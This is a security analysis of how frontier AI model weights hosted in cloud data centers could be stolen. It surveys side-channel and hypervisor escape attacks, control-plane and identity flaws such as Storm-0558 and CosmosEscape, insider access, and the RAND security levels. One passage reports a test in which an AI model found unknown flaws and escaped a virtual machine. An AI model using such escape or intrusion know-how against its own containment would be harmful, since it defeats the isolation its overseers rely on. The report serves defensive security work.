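On Google's N1 machines the attack read about one byte per second and stole a web server's private key from another virtual machine. It succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts and took 14.2 hours on average, nearly all of it spent finding the right place in memory. When the researchers ran heavy workloads on the same host to imitate a busy cloud, all ten further attempts succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average. The work went on for several months, and neither company's monitoring detected it.

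On Amazon's C5 machines, the same attack leaked only non-sensitive data about the host. Amazon's hypervisor leaves customers' memory out of its address map, so an attacker who exploits it finds little there to steal. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi, a vice president at Amazon Web Services (AWS), says that customers' data was not at risk. Hertogh and colleagues confirmed that the main route was closed. But AWS did not tell them exactly which memory the hypervisor leaves out, and they did not check every other place where customer data might pass.

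The researchers reported the attack to Google and AWS in May 2025 and published it that August. Linux developers removed the pattern the attack used, and both companies installed the fix. Google also added a defense similar to Amazon's on the affected machines and paid a reward of more than $150,000, the largest its cloud program had ever given. The researchers doubt that anyone can find all such patterns. Google had searched KVM for them in 2020 and removed the ones it found, but the researchers still found another.

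VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2025, works on newer chips. A virtual machine influences the guesses the processor makes while running the hypervisor's supporting software. On a host with an AMD Zen 4 processor, the attack read memory from an unmodified version of one such program, QEMU, at 32 bytes per second, according to the abstract reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering. SecurityWeek reports that it found and extracted a disk encryption key in 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page lists every generation of AMD's Zen processors and several of Intel's as affected. Linux now clears the stored guesses before the supporting software runs again. How much the flaw mattered at a given hyperscaler depends on whether it uses QEMU or its own software.

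New chips still need such repairs. The Hacker News reported in *Virtualization* that Google warned customers in November 2026 about three side channels in AMD's fifth-generation server processors. AMD had disclosed two of them for earlier models in 2025. Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines, but customers had to install an update to protect programs within the same virtual machine from each other.

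These leaks are far too slow to copy a model. One terabyte would take about 32,000 years at L1TF Reloaded's speed and about 1,000 years at VMScape's. The attacks also read the main processor's memory, while a running model's weights are mostly in the accelerators' own memory. But the attacks could leak an encryption key, because the 256-bit keys that RAND recommends for encrypting weights are only 32 bytes long. A thief with the key would still need a copy of the encrypted file, which may be in storage that many customers share.

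These attacks require an intruder to run code on the same physical machine, so a dedicated server stops them. But a developer with thousands of dedicated accelerator servers usually also rents smaller machines to handle log-ins, scheduling and keys. If those are ordinary virtual machines, the developer's smallest and most useful secrets are on servers it shares with other customers. RAND's SL3 rule against sharing devices that store keys covers this case. Following it costs little because these machines are a tiny part of the bill.

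### Hypervisor flaws, and AI models that find them

A flaw in the host's software can be much worse than a side channel, because it may give an intruder the whole machine at once. Several such flaws in Linux became public in 2026. One, Januscape, had been in KVM for about 16 years and affected both Intel and AMD hosts. The public demonstration only crashes the host, but Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered the flaw, says he has an unreleased version that takes control of it. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* notice warns that an intruder with that control could take over every other virtual machine on the server. The attack works only on hosts that let customers run virtual machines inside their own virtual machines, which not every provider allows.

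Another, PwnEscape, was in Linux's networking code, so it could defeat even a hypervisor with no flaws of its own. The hosting company Vercel had offered $1 million in prizes for breaking out of the isolated environments it sells. Yibelo says in *PwnEscape* that his firm found the flaw within three days using an experimental automated research system. He read host memory on Vercel's live service. He ran code on the host only in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Vercel worked with him on fixes and warned other providers, and there was no sign that criminals or states had used the flaw.

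AI models can now find such flaws with little help. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an August 2026 test in which an engineer asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine. With the latest versions of QEMU and a supporting library installed, the model worked for about 12 hours, found several previously unknown flaws in QEMU, KVM and that library, and escaped. The target was a developer's own computer with an older version of Linux, which is easier to attack than a hyperscaler's server. The model also tried to escape from Firecracker, Amazon's much smaller alternative to QEMU, but only crashed the machine.

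It is harder to tell whether AI has changed the overall rate of discovery. Nanos and colleagues counted published flaws in widely used AI infrastructure software and were surprised to find no clear increase in most of it. They did find a clear increase among members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using AI to find flaws. But published counts lag behind discovery. When Anthropic described the flaws its Mythos Preview model had found, more than 99 percent were still unpatched, so the company withheld the details.

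None of these demonstrations broke into the main virtual machine services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but they make it hard to assume that a state would fail to. RAND's SL5 attackers have budgets of up to $1 billion, while Google's competition for KVM flaws offers at most $250,000 for a full escape. Kim's flaw went unfixed for 16 years in code that anyone could read. A hypervisor might withstand an SL3 attacker for a long time if its owner patches it quickly, but at higher levels a developer has to plan for flaws the provider doesn't know about.

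### Smaller hypervisors and formal proofs

Cloud companies can respond by giving intruders less software to attack. Amazon's Nitro System moves networking, storage and overall control onto separate cards with their own processors, and AWS describes the remaining hypervisor as deliberately minimized. A small hypervisor is easier to inspect, and Firecracker's performance against GPT 5.6-Cyber suggests the approach helps. But a small program that runs on an ordinary Linux kernel is still exposed to flaws in that kernel, such as PwnEscape.

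Stricter separation of processor cores would also help. Google and Amazon were both using ordinary core scheduling when L1TF Reloaded read the hypervisor's memory. A stricter version leaves one half of a core idle whenever the hypervisor is using the other half, which greatly reduces performance. Researchers have also proposed running the hypervisor on cores that no customer uses. A frontier developer can get most of the benefit by renting whole servers.

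Amazon has gone further with the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program beneath the rest of the Nitro hypervisor. It controls the translation tables that confine each virtual machine to its own memory, and the rest of the hypervisor must go through it to reach anything that belongs to a customer. Amazon announced the engine in December 2025, and Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that it is now generally available on all instances that use Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose processor.

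The engine stands out because it has a formal proof that it works. Testing checks a program in a limited number of situations, while a formal proof covers every situation that a mathematical model of the program allows. A computer checks each step of the proof. The proof had about 260,000 lines when Mulligan announced it in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025), and about 330,000 in the 2026 account by Chong, Dockins and colleagues.

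Its confidentiality result is a form of noninterference. If any two runs of the system differ only in one virtual machine's private data, an outside observer sees the same thing in both, apart from information that the virtual machine is allowed to release. What the observer sees therefore can't otherwise depend on the private data. The integrity result is that operations on one virtual machine never change the private state of another. The team also proved that the engine meets its specification and is free of memory errors, which cause many escapes.

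The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. It covers the requests that create, run and shut down virtual machines, power management, various utility functions and part of the handling of memory faults. Chong and colleagues list two areas still to come: the management of PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to a virtual machine. The first gap matters because accelerators, which hold the weights, usually connect to a server as PCI devices. As for the second, another 2026 flaw in KVM, described in VPNCentral's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability*, was in the virtual interrupt controller for Arm processors, the family that includes Graviton5. KVM is different software from the engine, but the flaw suggests that this component is easy to get wrong.

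Saidi notes that the proof also assumes the correctness of the hardware and of the compiler, which translates the engine's source code into processor instructions. According to the University of Washington's *Isabelle/HOL* page, the proof rests on a specification of Graviton5's architecture. It therefore would not carry over to the Intel and AMD servers that house many of the world's accelerators.

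A proof about information leaks also covers only the channels in its model. The operating system kernel seL4 has some of the best-known proofs of this kind, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that its confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels. L1TF Reloaded and VMScape both depend on timing, so a proof like Amazon's would not rule out a new flaw in the processor, even if the proof is correct. The engine's design should still limit the damage, because it keeps the rest of the hypervisor away from customers' memory. A similar defense protected Amazon's customers from L1TF Reloaded.

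Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would give outsiders a much better basis for trusting them. The engine is strong evidence that a hyperscaler can prevent a large class of escapes between virtual machines. An AI company that rents whole servers already avoids most of that danger, but it is still exposed through the network cards, the switches and the software that issues commands. The proof covers whether the engine correctly carries out a command to create or shut down a virtual machine, but not whether the person who issued the command was authorized to do so.

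## Control planes that serve every customer

A developer that rents whole servers does not share that hardware with other customers, but it still orders, configures and deletes the servers through the same control plane as everyone else in the region. A failure in the control plane can expose every customer of a service at once, and a group working for a state exploited such a failure in 2023.

### The path of one request

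Engineers at AI companies routinely copy a storage volume that holds a checkpoint and attach the copy to a new machine for testing and recovery, and a thief would want to do the same thing.

The provider first has to identify who is making a request. When the engineer logs in, the identity service issues a token, a digital pass containing her identity and the customer she works for, and signs it with a secret signing key. The storage service later checks the signature with the matching public key. To save time across millions of requests, it often does this without confirming with the identity service that the token was issued there. Anyone who steals the signing key can therefore forge valid tokens in the name of any customer whose services accept that key.

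The storage service then checks whether policy allows this engineer to copy this volume and, most importantly, whether the customer named in the token owns it. If a programmer leaves out the ownership check, a genuine token from one customer works on another customer's volumes.

An orchestration program then splits the request into jobs, such as copying the volume, reserving a machine and fetching the key that decrypts the data. It usually runs these jobs with the provider's internal credentials, because customers have no rights on the storage servers. Those credentials may cover many customers. An intruder might steal them, or might trick the program into using them on the wrong customer's data (a "confused deputy" attack).

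Finally, software on the storage servers, the host and the network card executes the jobs. It trusts the orchestration program and is seldom told who made the request, so an intruder who can send it commands directly bypasses all the earlier checks.

Encrypting the volume may not help if the provider's key service holds the key, because the service releases it based on the same tokens and rules, and the thief receives a readable copy. If the developer encrypts checkpoints with keys the provider never holds, the thief would get only unreadable files.

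### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, reported that the group has ties to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

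The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, but it stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. The key should still have opened only consumer mailboxes, but Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys in one common list without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. This flaw let the group use the key to open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

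The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June through an alert its staff had built on a log that Microsoft sold as a premium extra. Between June 24 and July 3, Microsoft revoked the key, fixed the faulty check and replaced other signing keys.

Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still did not know how the group got the key when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work nine months later. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of memory saved when a program fails. It soon realized that it had no dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought, and had looked for documents about Azure's management and identity systems. Microsoft suspects that the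 2021 and 2023 intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence. The Board called the 2023 intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

The group stole email, not model weights, and the review does not describe it controlling customers' servers or storage. The key could also have given access to some other Microsoft applications, though Microsoft believes the group used it only for mail. The case is still the strongest evidence in this area because it was a real attack carried out in a state's interest. Investigators link the group to the 2009 Operation Aurora attacks on Google and others, and to the 2011 theft of authentication secrets from the security company RSA. Attackers with that history would know what to look for at a company that hosts weights.

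### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

In July 2025, a security researcher found a flaw in Entra ID, the identity service that businesses use to control access to Azure and Microsoft 365. The flaw made it possible to impersonate other customers' users without stealing a signing key. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the researcher's account, explains that Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on users' behalf when communicating with each other. An old programming interface didn't properly check which customer these tokens came from, so a token from the researcher's own test account worked for any user of any other customer, including top administrators.

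Those administrators can grant themselves rights over their company's Azure resources, so the flaw potentially extended to machines and storage. Customers couldn't have protected themselves, because their rules for restricting log-ins didn't apply to Actor tokens. Only Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate versions of its cloud with their own signing keys, were likely unaffected.

The researcher reported the flaw on July 14. Microsoft fixed it worldwide on July 17, added further restrictions in August, and assigned it a public identifier in September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, gives its severity as 10 out of 10.

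Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw, and the researcher tested it only on accounts they were allowed to use. Microsoft's finding is only partly reassuring, because customers had no record of Actor tokens being issued or of data being read through the old interface. The logs usually did record changes, so a thief who granted themselves access to a developer's storage would probably have left an entry, but under a real administrator's name.

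### Two failures in one database service

Azure's Cosmos DB is a database service with many large customers. In August 2021, researchers at the security company Wiz found a set of flaws in it that they named ChaosDB. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* describes a notebook feature that let customers run code next to their data. Code in one programming language ran with full administrator rights, and the firewall rules meant to contain it were in the same container, so that code could delete them. Once past the firewall, the researchers obtained internal keys for managing the service, which gave them unrestricted access to the databases of several thousand customers.

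Even customers who never used the notebook feature could be at risk. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, Microsoft had been turning it on by default for new accounts since February 2021 and turning it off after three days if nobody used it. A thief who took an account's main key during those days could have kept using it long afterward. Microsoft's *Update on vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook feature* (2021) says the company mitigated the flaw immediately after the report on August 12 and found that nobody had accessed customer data through it. If the research might have exposed a customer's keys, Microsoft told that customer to replace them.

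Four years later, Cosmos DB still had a secret that gave access to every account. Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, published in July 2026, describes how researchers broke out of the restricted environment in which the service ran one type of query. They reached a gateway that handled requests for many customers, and from there a signing key that could be used to retrieve the main key of any Cosmos DB account in any region. Even accounts that customers had closed to the public internet were exposed, because the gateway enforced that restriction.

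Wiz reported the flaw on November 20, 2025, and Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours. Microsoft took until July 2026 to replace the underlying design in every region. It eliminated the universal key and found no unauthorized activity beyond the researchers' tests.

Microsoft's own services, including Entra ID, Teams and Copilot, also store data in Cosmos DB, and Wiz says an attacker could potentially have reached their databases too. A developer that has never used Cosmos DB may still depend on it through Entra ID, Azure's identity system. Wiz did not demonstrate an attack that went from the database to the identity system, so it is uncertain how far an intruder could have gone.

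### Comparable cases at Google and Amazon

Google's Apigee service sits between companies' internal systems and their users. Google runs it in a separate project for each customer, but Amiad reports in *GatewayToHeaven* that an analytics program in each project could read and write storage that held data from all customers. The data included access tokens belonging to customers' users. Amiad says Google fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it.

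Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes a more worrying flaw for model weights. An attacker could misuse Apigee's internal accounts to read arbitrary files in other customers' cloud storage, the kind of storage where developers keep checkpoints.

In another case, a simple permission check was missing. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) disclosed in July that a logged-in attacker could have taken over other customers' code repositories in three data services. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14934* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government-backed vulnerability database, dates the flaw from October 2025 to May 10, 2026, and rates its severity 9.4 out of 10.

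Two more flaws affected Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and serving models. In both, Google's software gave storage areas predictable names, so an attacker could create one first and wait for a victim to use it. In February 2026, Google Cloud listed model theft among the possible results of the first flaw. The second flaw, which Google fixed in March and April, was in the software customers use to upload models. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, showed that an attacker could use this flaw to run code in Google's serving systems and steal a credential. In the team's test environment, the credential gave access to files from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including a complete model with its weights. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reported that the team saw no real attacks.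 The attack depended on the victim using default settings, and a frontier developer with its own serving software would probably have avoided it.

Amazon's most serious recent case involved a flaw in how it builds software. Wiz's *CodeBreach* (January 2026) describes a faulty filter that should have let only approved people start automated builds from four of Amazon's public code repositories. In August 2025, Wiz's researchers got past the filter and took administrative control of the repository for a JavaScript library used in Amazon's web console, where customers manage their accounts. Wiz argues that an attacker could have inserted malicious code into the console and threatened every AWS account. This is an inference, since the researchers stopped after taking over the repository. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) says that no inappropriate code entered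 the repositories, nobody else had exploited the error, and the company fixed the filters within 48 hours.

In July 2025, an attacker had already exploited a similar mistake to put malicious code into an official release of an extension for Amazon Q, the company's coding assistant. The code ran on users' computers, but a typing error stopped it from doing what the attacker intended. In September 2026, AWS (2026) disclosed that a security plugin had failed to check who owned a storage area, which might have exposed customers' source code and credentials.

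No customer in these Amazon cases reached another customer's machines through the control plane. That doesn't prove Amazon's control plane is safer than Microsoft's, because the public record depends partly on what each company discloses and where researchers look. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that cloud companies do not always publish flaws they can fix without their customers' help.

### Control below the operating system

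The provider can also reach a server through the baseboard management controller on its management network. Anyone who controls it can restart the server, view its screen, start it from a different disk image, and replace its firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. On some hardware, the controller can also read the server's main memory. The developer's security software runs inside the operating system, so it detects little of this.

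During training, the weights are mostly in the accelerators' memory, which the controller generally cannot read. An intruder could instead restart one server with altered software and let it rejoin the job. Hardware at these sites fails daily, so the scheduler might treat the server as a repaired machine and give it part of the model, along with credentials for loading the latest checkpoint. One server in a large job needs only a fraction of the weights, but those credentials may give access to the entire checkpoint.

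An intrusion into one server can spread to others. Many servers run the same firmware, so a flaw or password that opens one server's controller may open the rest. A provider typically manages thousands of servers from a few central systems, and an intruder who takes over those systems can command them all. If the provider lets controllers communicate freely with each other, an intruder can also use one compromised server to reach its neighbors.

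This danger follows from how the equipment works, but none of the documented attacks above used it. SemiAnalysis's testers found open management networks at some neoclouds, but the only data they reported seeing was metadata. A provider can reduce the risk by letting each controller communicate only with the central systems and by accepting only signed firmware. The developer can add attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is and which software it is running. If the developer, rather than the provider, checks that statement before releasing any weights, the provider's control plane cannot add an altered machine to the job on its own.

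### Remedies, tested against the known failures

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended token and key designs that at least one large provider already used. Google, for example, records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so a forged token would have no matching record. Amazon derives signing keys that authorize only a specific action, and Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair. Any of these designs would probably have stopped Storm-0558 or greatly reduced its reach. In 2024 the Board also advised all providers to consider keys that work for only one customer, but Cosmos DB kept its universal key for more than a year after that. A provider can therefore improve its main identity system and still leave a similar weakness in another service.

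A provider can go further by creating a **separate identity partition**, a group of regions with its own accounts and signing keys, where tokens from the public cloud are not valid. Microsoft's national clouds are an example. *One Token to rule them all* says the Entra ID attack probably could not have crossed into them from the public cloud, because their keys are separate, but would probably have worked between customers inside the same national cloud. The researcher had no access to a national cloud and could not test either claim. A partition like GovCloud might therefore not protect a developer from a state whose own company had passed the screening.

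Storm-0558 also showed how a partition can fail. Microsoft managed its consumer and business keys in separate systems, but software on the business side accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. Separate keys help only if every service that checks tokens rejects those signed with keys from outside its partition. A partition also usually runs the same software as the public cloud, so an attacker can study a flaw in one and use it in the other.

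**Cells** divide a service into many small copies, each with its own servers and a limited number of customers. Providers use them mainly to stop a fault from taking down an entire region. They can also contain an intruder, but only if they share no secrets or storage. Cosmos DB's universal key worked in every region, and Apigee's separate projects all used the same storage areas. A developer considering a dedicated cell should ask whether any credential inside it works elsewhere and whether any outside credential works in it. If neither does, the cell is close to a partition with one customer.

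**A control plane run by the customer** removes the provider from most of the request path. The developer rents bare metal and runs its own log-in system, scheduler, storage and key service. An intruder with a forged provider token could not use it to copy a checkpoint, because the developer's storage would reject it. ChaosDB, CosmosEscape and the Entra ID flaw would not have exposed weights held this way, provided the developer did not use Entra ID for its own log-ins.

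The provider could still restart servers, change firmware and reconfigure the network, so this remedy works against a compromised provider only if it is combined with attestation or developer control of the management network. The developer would also have to run a lot of difficult software. Amazon and Google employ large teams to defend their control planes, and the faulty shared clusters in SemiAnalysis's survey show how badly smaller operators can do. The developer's task is easier in one respect, because its system does not have to serve strangers or accept their code.

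**One-way update channels**, such as data diodes, can carry software updates into the site without letting data out. A diode would not stop a malicious update. It would have let through the Amazon Q attacker's code, which arrived in an official release. But malicious code that enters this way needs another exit to send weights to a thief. The developer can also hold updates for inspection, though this leaves known flaws open for longer. The provider receives no confirmation through the diode that an update worked, and no automatic fault reports. If it adds a return connection for support, it gives up much of the protection.

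### What still connects a dedicated cluster

The table lists the usual connections between a dedicated cluster or room and the provider's shared systems, what an intruder who controlled each connection might do, and how far the developer can remove it.

| Connection | What an intruder could do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider account and identity system | Order, change or delete machines; open provider-run storage | Use its own log-ins inside the cluster, though it still needs the provider's account to rent machines |
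| Key service | Decrypt stored checkpoints | Keep keys in its own hardware |
| Object storage | Copy or delete checkpoint files | Run storage inside the cluster, or encrypt files before they leave it |
| Network configuration | Copy or redirect traffic; connect another customer's machines | Encrypt traffic where speed allows, or take over the switches |
| Management network | Restart servers with other software; replace firmware | Require attestation, or have the provider hand over or disconnect the controllers |
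| Updates and drivers | Bring altered code into the cluster | Inspect and delay updates, while still relying on their makers |
| Monitoring | Observe activity; run commands if the monitoring program has administrator rights | Refuse the provider's programs on its servers and export only a few readings |

The developer can take over storage, keys and its own log-ins without asking much of the provider. The management network is harder to take over, because the provider uses it to detect faults, replace failed machines and prepare servers for the next customer. In arrangement C, and in most versions of D, those functions stay connected to the control plane that runs the public region. An intruder in that control plane could interfere with the machines that hold the weights, even if the developer had removed every other connection.

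To break this last connection, the provider would have to give the developer control of the management network or operate a separate one for that site, with its own tools and credentials. RAND's SL4 rules appear to require something like this, and the draft SL5 Standard certainly does. The provider could still supply the building, power and hardware, but it could no longer run the cluster as part of its cloud.

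## What the provider's staff and systems can reach

A separate management network protects a developer from intruders in the provider's shared systems, but the provider's employees still have to open the racks, deal with outages and install updates. An attacker who recruits one of them may not need to steal a key or exploit a software flaw.

RAND's experts gave SL3-class attackers a 60 to 80 percent chance of recruiting someone at an average company through bribes or persuasion, and the most capable states more than 80 percent. They thought those states could also usually place a trained candidate in a sensitive job. Recruiters can lie about whom they work for. For example, one might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that helping would slow it down.

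### Five kinds of access

**Technicians** replace parts, cables and drives. They rarely have passwords to a customer's systems, but they can steal a drive, plug a device into a port or install an altered part. Encrypting drives, escorting technicians and inspecting equipment regularly reduce these risks.

**Engineers with emergency privileges** can do more, and can do it remotely. Many companies keep "break-glass" accounts that bypass normal approvals during an outage. On a conventional server, such an account may control the whole host, including the memory of its virtual machines. To limit this access, a provider can require a second person's approval, ask the customer first, or build servers without such accounts.

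**Support staff** mostly see what the customer shows them. A customer's engineer trying to restart a stalled training run might share her screen or send a crash dump that happens to contain keys or pieces of the weights. The person helping her may be in another country; Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department systems until 2025. The customer can limit this exposure by having its own staff type the commands and check every file before sending it.

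**Teams that sign firmware and updates** could expose every server that installs their software. A malicious update with a valid signature passes the checks that would stop an outsider's code. The provider can require several people to review each change, and the developer can test updates before accepting them. Attestation helps less because it identifies the software on a machine but doesn't show that the software is harmless.

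Governments can order a company to use any of these routes, sometimes in secret. If the customer holds the encryption keys, such an order yields little from stored files, but running machines are harder to protect.

### Servers without an operator login

An administrator of a conventional server can log in and run any command. Amazon says nobody can do this on the Nitro servers it introduced in 2017, and calls this design "zero operator access". AWSInsider (2024) reported that Amazon extends the claim to data on accelerators, including Nvidia's chips and its own Trainium, and names model weights among the data that the operator must be unable to access.

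Amazon's operators still have to restart servers and diagnose faults, which they do through a fixed set of commands. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), a review for the security consultancy NCC Group, describes the process. An operator first obtains a short-lived token that covers only particular commands and machines. The server checks the operator's authority independently before it acts. Amazon logs every request, including refused ones, and monitors the logs for suspicious patterns. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period.

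None of the commands reads a customer's data, moves it somewhere easier to reach or weakens its protection. The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing these limits. New software reaches a server only through a deployment service that accepts tested and signed releases. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* adds that a dedicated controller receives the commands over an encrypted connection.

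Redford and Kuan upheld all seven of Amazon's security claims and found no gap in the design that would undermine them. But Amazon commissioned the review, and the reviewers relied on its documents and interviews with its engineers. They did no hands-on testing and could not confirm that the servers matched the design. They did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards or physical security. Nor did they examine accelerators separately, so the claim about weights in accelerator memory rests mainly on Amazon's word. The review is good evidence that Amazon designed its system to prevent routine staff access, but much weaker evidence that a state could not find another way in.

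AWS (2026) says its service terms make the limits on operator access legally binding. That gives the company a reason to keep its promise, but a lawsuit can't recover stolen weights.

This design takes power away from many operators, so the people who write, review and sign Nitro's software become more attractive targets than the operators. According to Redford and Kuan, Amazon's procedures would stop even a malicious Nitro developer from inserting unauthorized functions. Those procedures should stop a lone insider, but an SL5 attacker has several years and could recruit both a developer and a reviewer, or hide a flaw subtle enough to pass an honest review.

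### Customer approval and customer-held keys

Some providers allow staff access but let the customer control it. Microsoft sells this service as Customer Lockbox, and Google as Access Approval. An engineer requests access and states the reason, and the customer approves or refuses the request. Approved access is temporary, and the provider logs what the engineer does.

This approval system works well against curious or careless staff, but less well against a dishonest provider, because the provider runs both the system and its log. It also covers only the access routes that the provider has connected to it. Microsoft's service doesn't apply to legal demands, or to emergencies outside the company's standard procedures. A developer can at least have the logs copied to its own systems immediately, so that nobody at the provider can secretly edit the only copy.

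Keys held by the customer offer stronger protection for stored weights. A typical arrangement has four steps:

1. The developer encrypts a checkpoint with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves its own hardware security module.
2. A machine that needs to run the model asks the module for the data key and sends an attestation of its hardware and software.
3. The module compares the attestation with a list of approved configurations. If they match, it decrypts the data key and sends it to the machine over an encrypted connection.
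4. The machine decrypts the checkpoint and loads the weights into the accelerators' memory.

These steps protect the stored file, but once the weights are loaded, an intruder who controls the machine may be able to copy them from memory without using the key. Withdrawing the master key would stop other machines from loading the model, but it would not erase the copies already in memory. The weights are exposed in this way for most of their useful life. Confidential computing is meant to prevent the operator from reading the weights even while they are in memory.

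The third step also depends on who supplies the evidence about the machine's state. AWS customers can use NitroTPM and Nitro Enclaves to attest to a system's state and manage keys. Amazon designs the hardware behind both, so customers are checking Amazon's machine with evidence from Amazon's own technology. This helps against a rogue employee, but much less against Amazon itself or a government that can direct it.

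### Governments that can compel a provider

RAND's list of attacks includes "organizationally approved access", in which a company's leaders knowingly let an outsider in. Its example is Carnivore, a tool that the FBI used with court authorization to monitor internet traffic around 2000. The experts gave the most capable states a more than 80 percent chance of obtaining such access from an average company.

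The simplest legal order is for stored data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction may have to hand over data it controls, even if it is stored abroad. If the developer holds the keys, the provider can hand over only an encrypted checkpoint.

An order to change the system is more dangerous. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful. A similar order could require a cloud company to sign an update that exposes running machines. Redford and Kuan say their review gives no assurance that Amazon won't depart from its policy in the future, by choice or under compulsion.

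A developer that runs its own site is still subject to its home government. According to Just Security, the US Commerce Department lifted controls on certain Anthropic models on June 30, 2026, after two weeks of negotiation, and the company could then begin restoring access. But a developer that receives an order knows about it and can challenge it, while a provider under a secrecy order might comply without telling its customer.

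For a US developer worried about theft by a foreign state, the greater danger is that the state will pressure a provider with staff, subsidiaries or data centers in its territory. The developer can require that only people and systems in a country it trusts have access to its site. This helps against legal orders but doesn't fully protect against extortion because, as RAND notes, states can also threaten an employee's family.

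### What the security levels ask of these people

RAND's SL3 rules ban third-party access to the weights, but it is unclear how the ban applies to a cloud host. Another SL3 rule requires the developer to verify that a supplier's security matches its own if the supplier's employees, code or services could reach sensitive material, including weights. Together, the rules suggest that a cloud company may host weights at SL3 if the developer has checked the company's staff controls as well as its software.

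SL4 bars third parties from the protected setup as well as from the weights. Amazon could argue that Nitro keeps its operators away from the weights because they have no command that reads customers' data. But Amazon's technicians can still physically reach the machines. RAND also requires that no single person or pair of people be able to reach the setup without further approval. For people with direct access to the weights, RAND recommends a program comparable to the one the US uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons.

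The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every job one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and everything they do must be logged. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.

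All employees complete a "Private SF-86", modeled on the form for US security clearance applicants. For the top two tiers, the developer also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Employees at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 and above must also report travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

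Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They call private vetting "inherently limited", since a company can use only sources it can lawfully access, and say developers may need government help. They also do not resolve how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois allow the necessary monitoring.

The US government may help AI companies vet staff. Just Security reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of support. It is unclear whether this would extend to a cloud company's technicians.

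The draft does not say who must employ the SenL-5 staff, so a provider's technicians could in principle qualify. They would have to accept background checks, monitoring and limits on later jobs for the sake of one customer. The provider would also have to keep them at that customer's site, whereas it normally sends technicians wherever something has broken.

### Replacing a failed accelerator tray

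A tray is a removable rack shelf that holds several accelerators, along with main processors, network cards and often drives. Suppose a tray fails during a training run in a dedicated hall that the provider operates (arrangement D).

A provider technician disconnects the failed tray and replaces it while the job continues on a spare. The provider's management system then installs firmware on the new tray and tests it. The old tray goes to a workbench and perhaps back to the manufacturer under warranty, so couriers and repair staff may handle it too.

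The table shows what might still be on it.

| Part of the failed tray | What may remain after the power is off | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Part of the weights, fading soon after power is lost | Keep the tray under guard until the memory has cleared |
| Main memory | Keys and pieces of a checkpoint, for longer if someone chills the chips | The same |
| Drives | Saved checkpoints, logs and crash dumps, for years | Encrypt them from the start, then destroy them |
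| Network card and management controller | Credentials, settings and any altered firmware | Cancel the credentials; destroy the parts or reinstall their software |

Memory chips lose their contents gradually after a computer loses power, and RAND's list of attacks cites 2008 research from Princeton on recovering encryption keys from them. The drives are a bigger worry because one saved checkpoint could contain the whole model. A tray that won't start may be impossible to erase, so the developer has to encrypt everything before anything fails.

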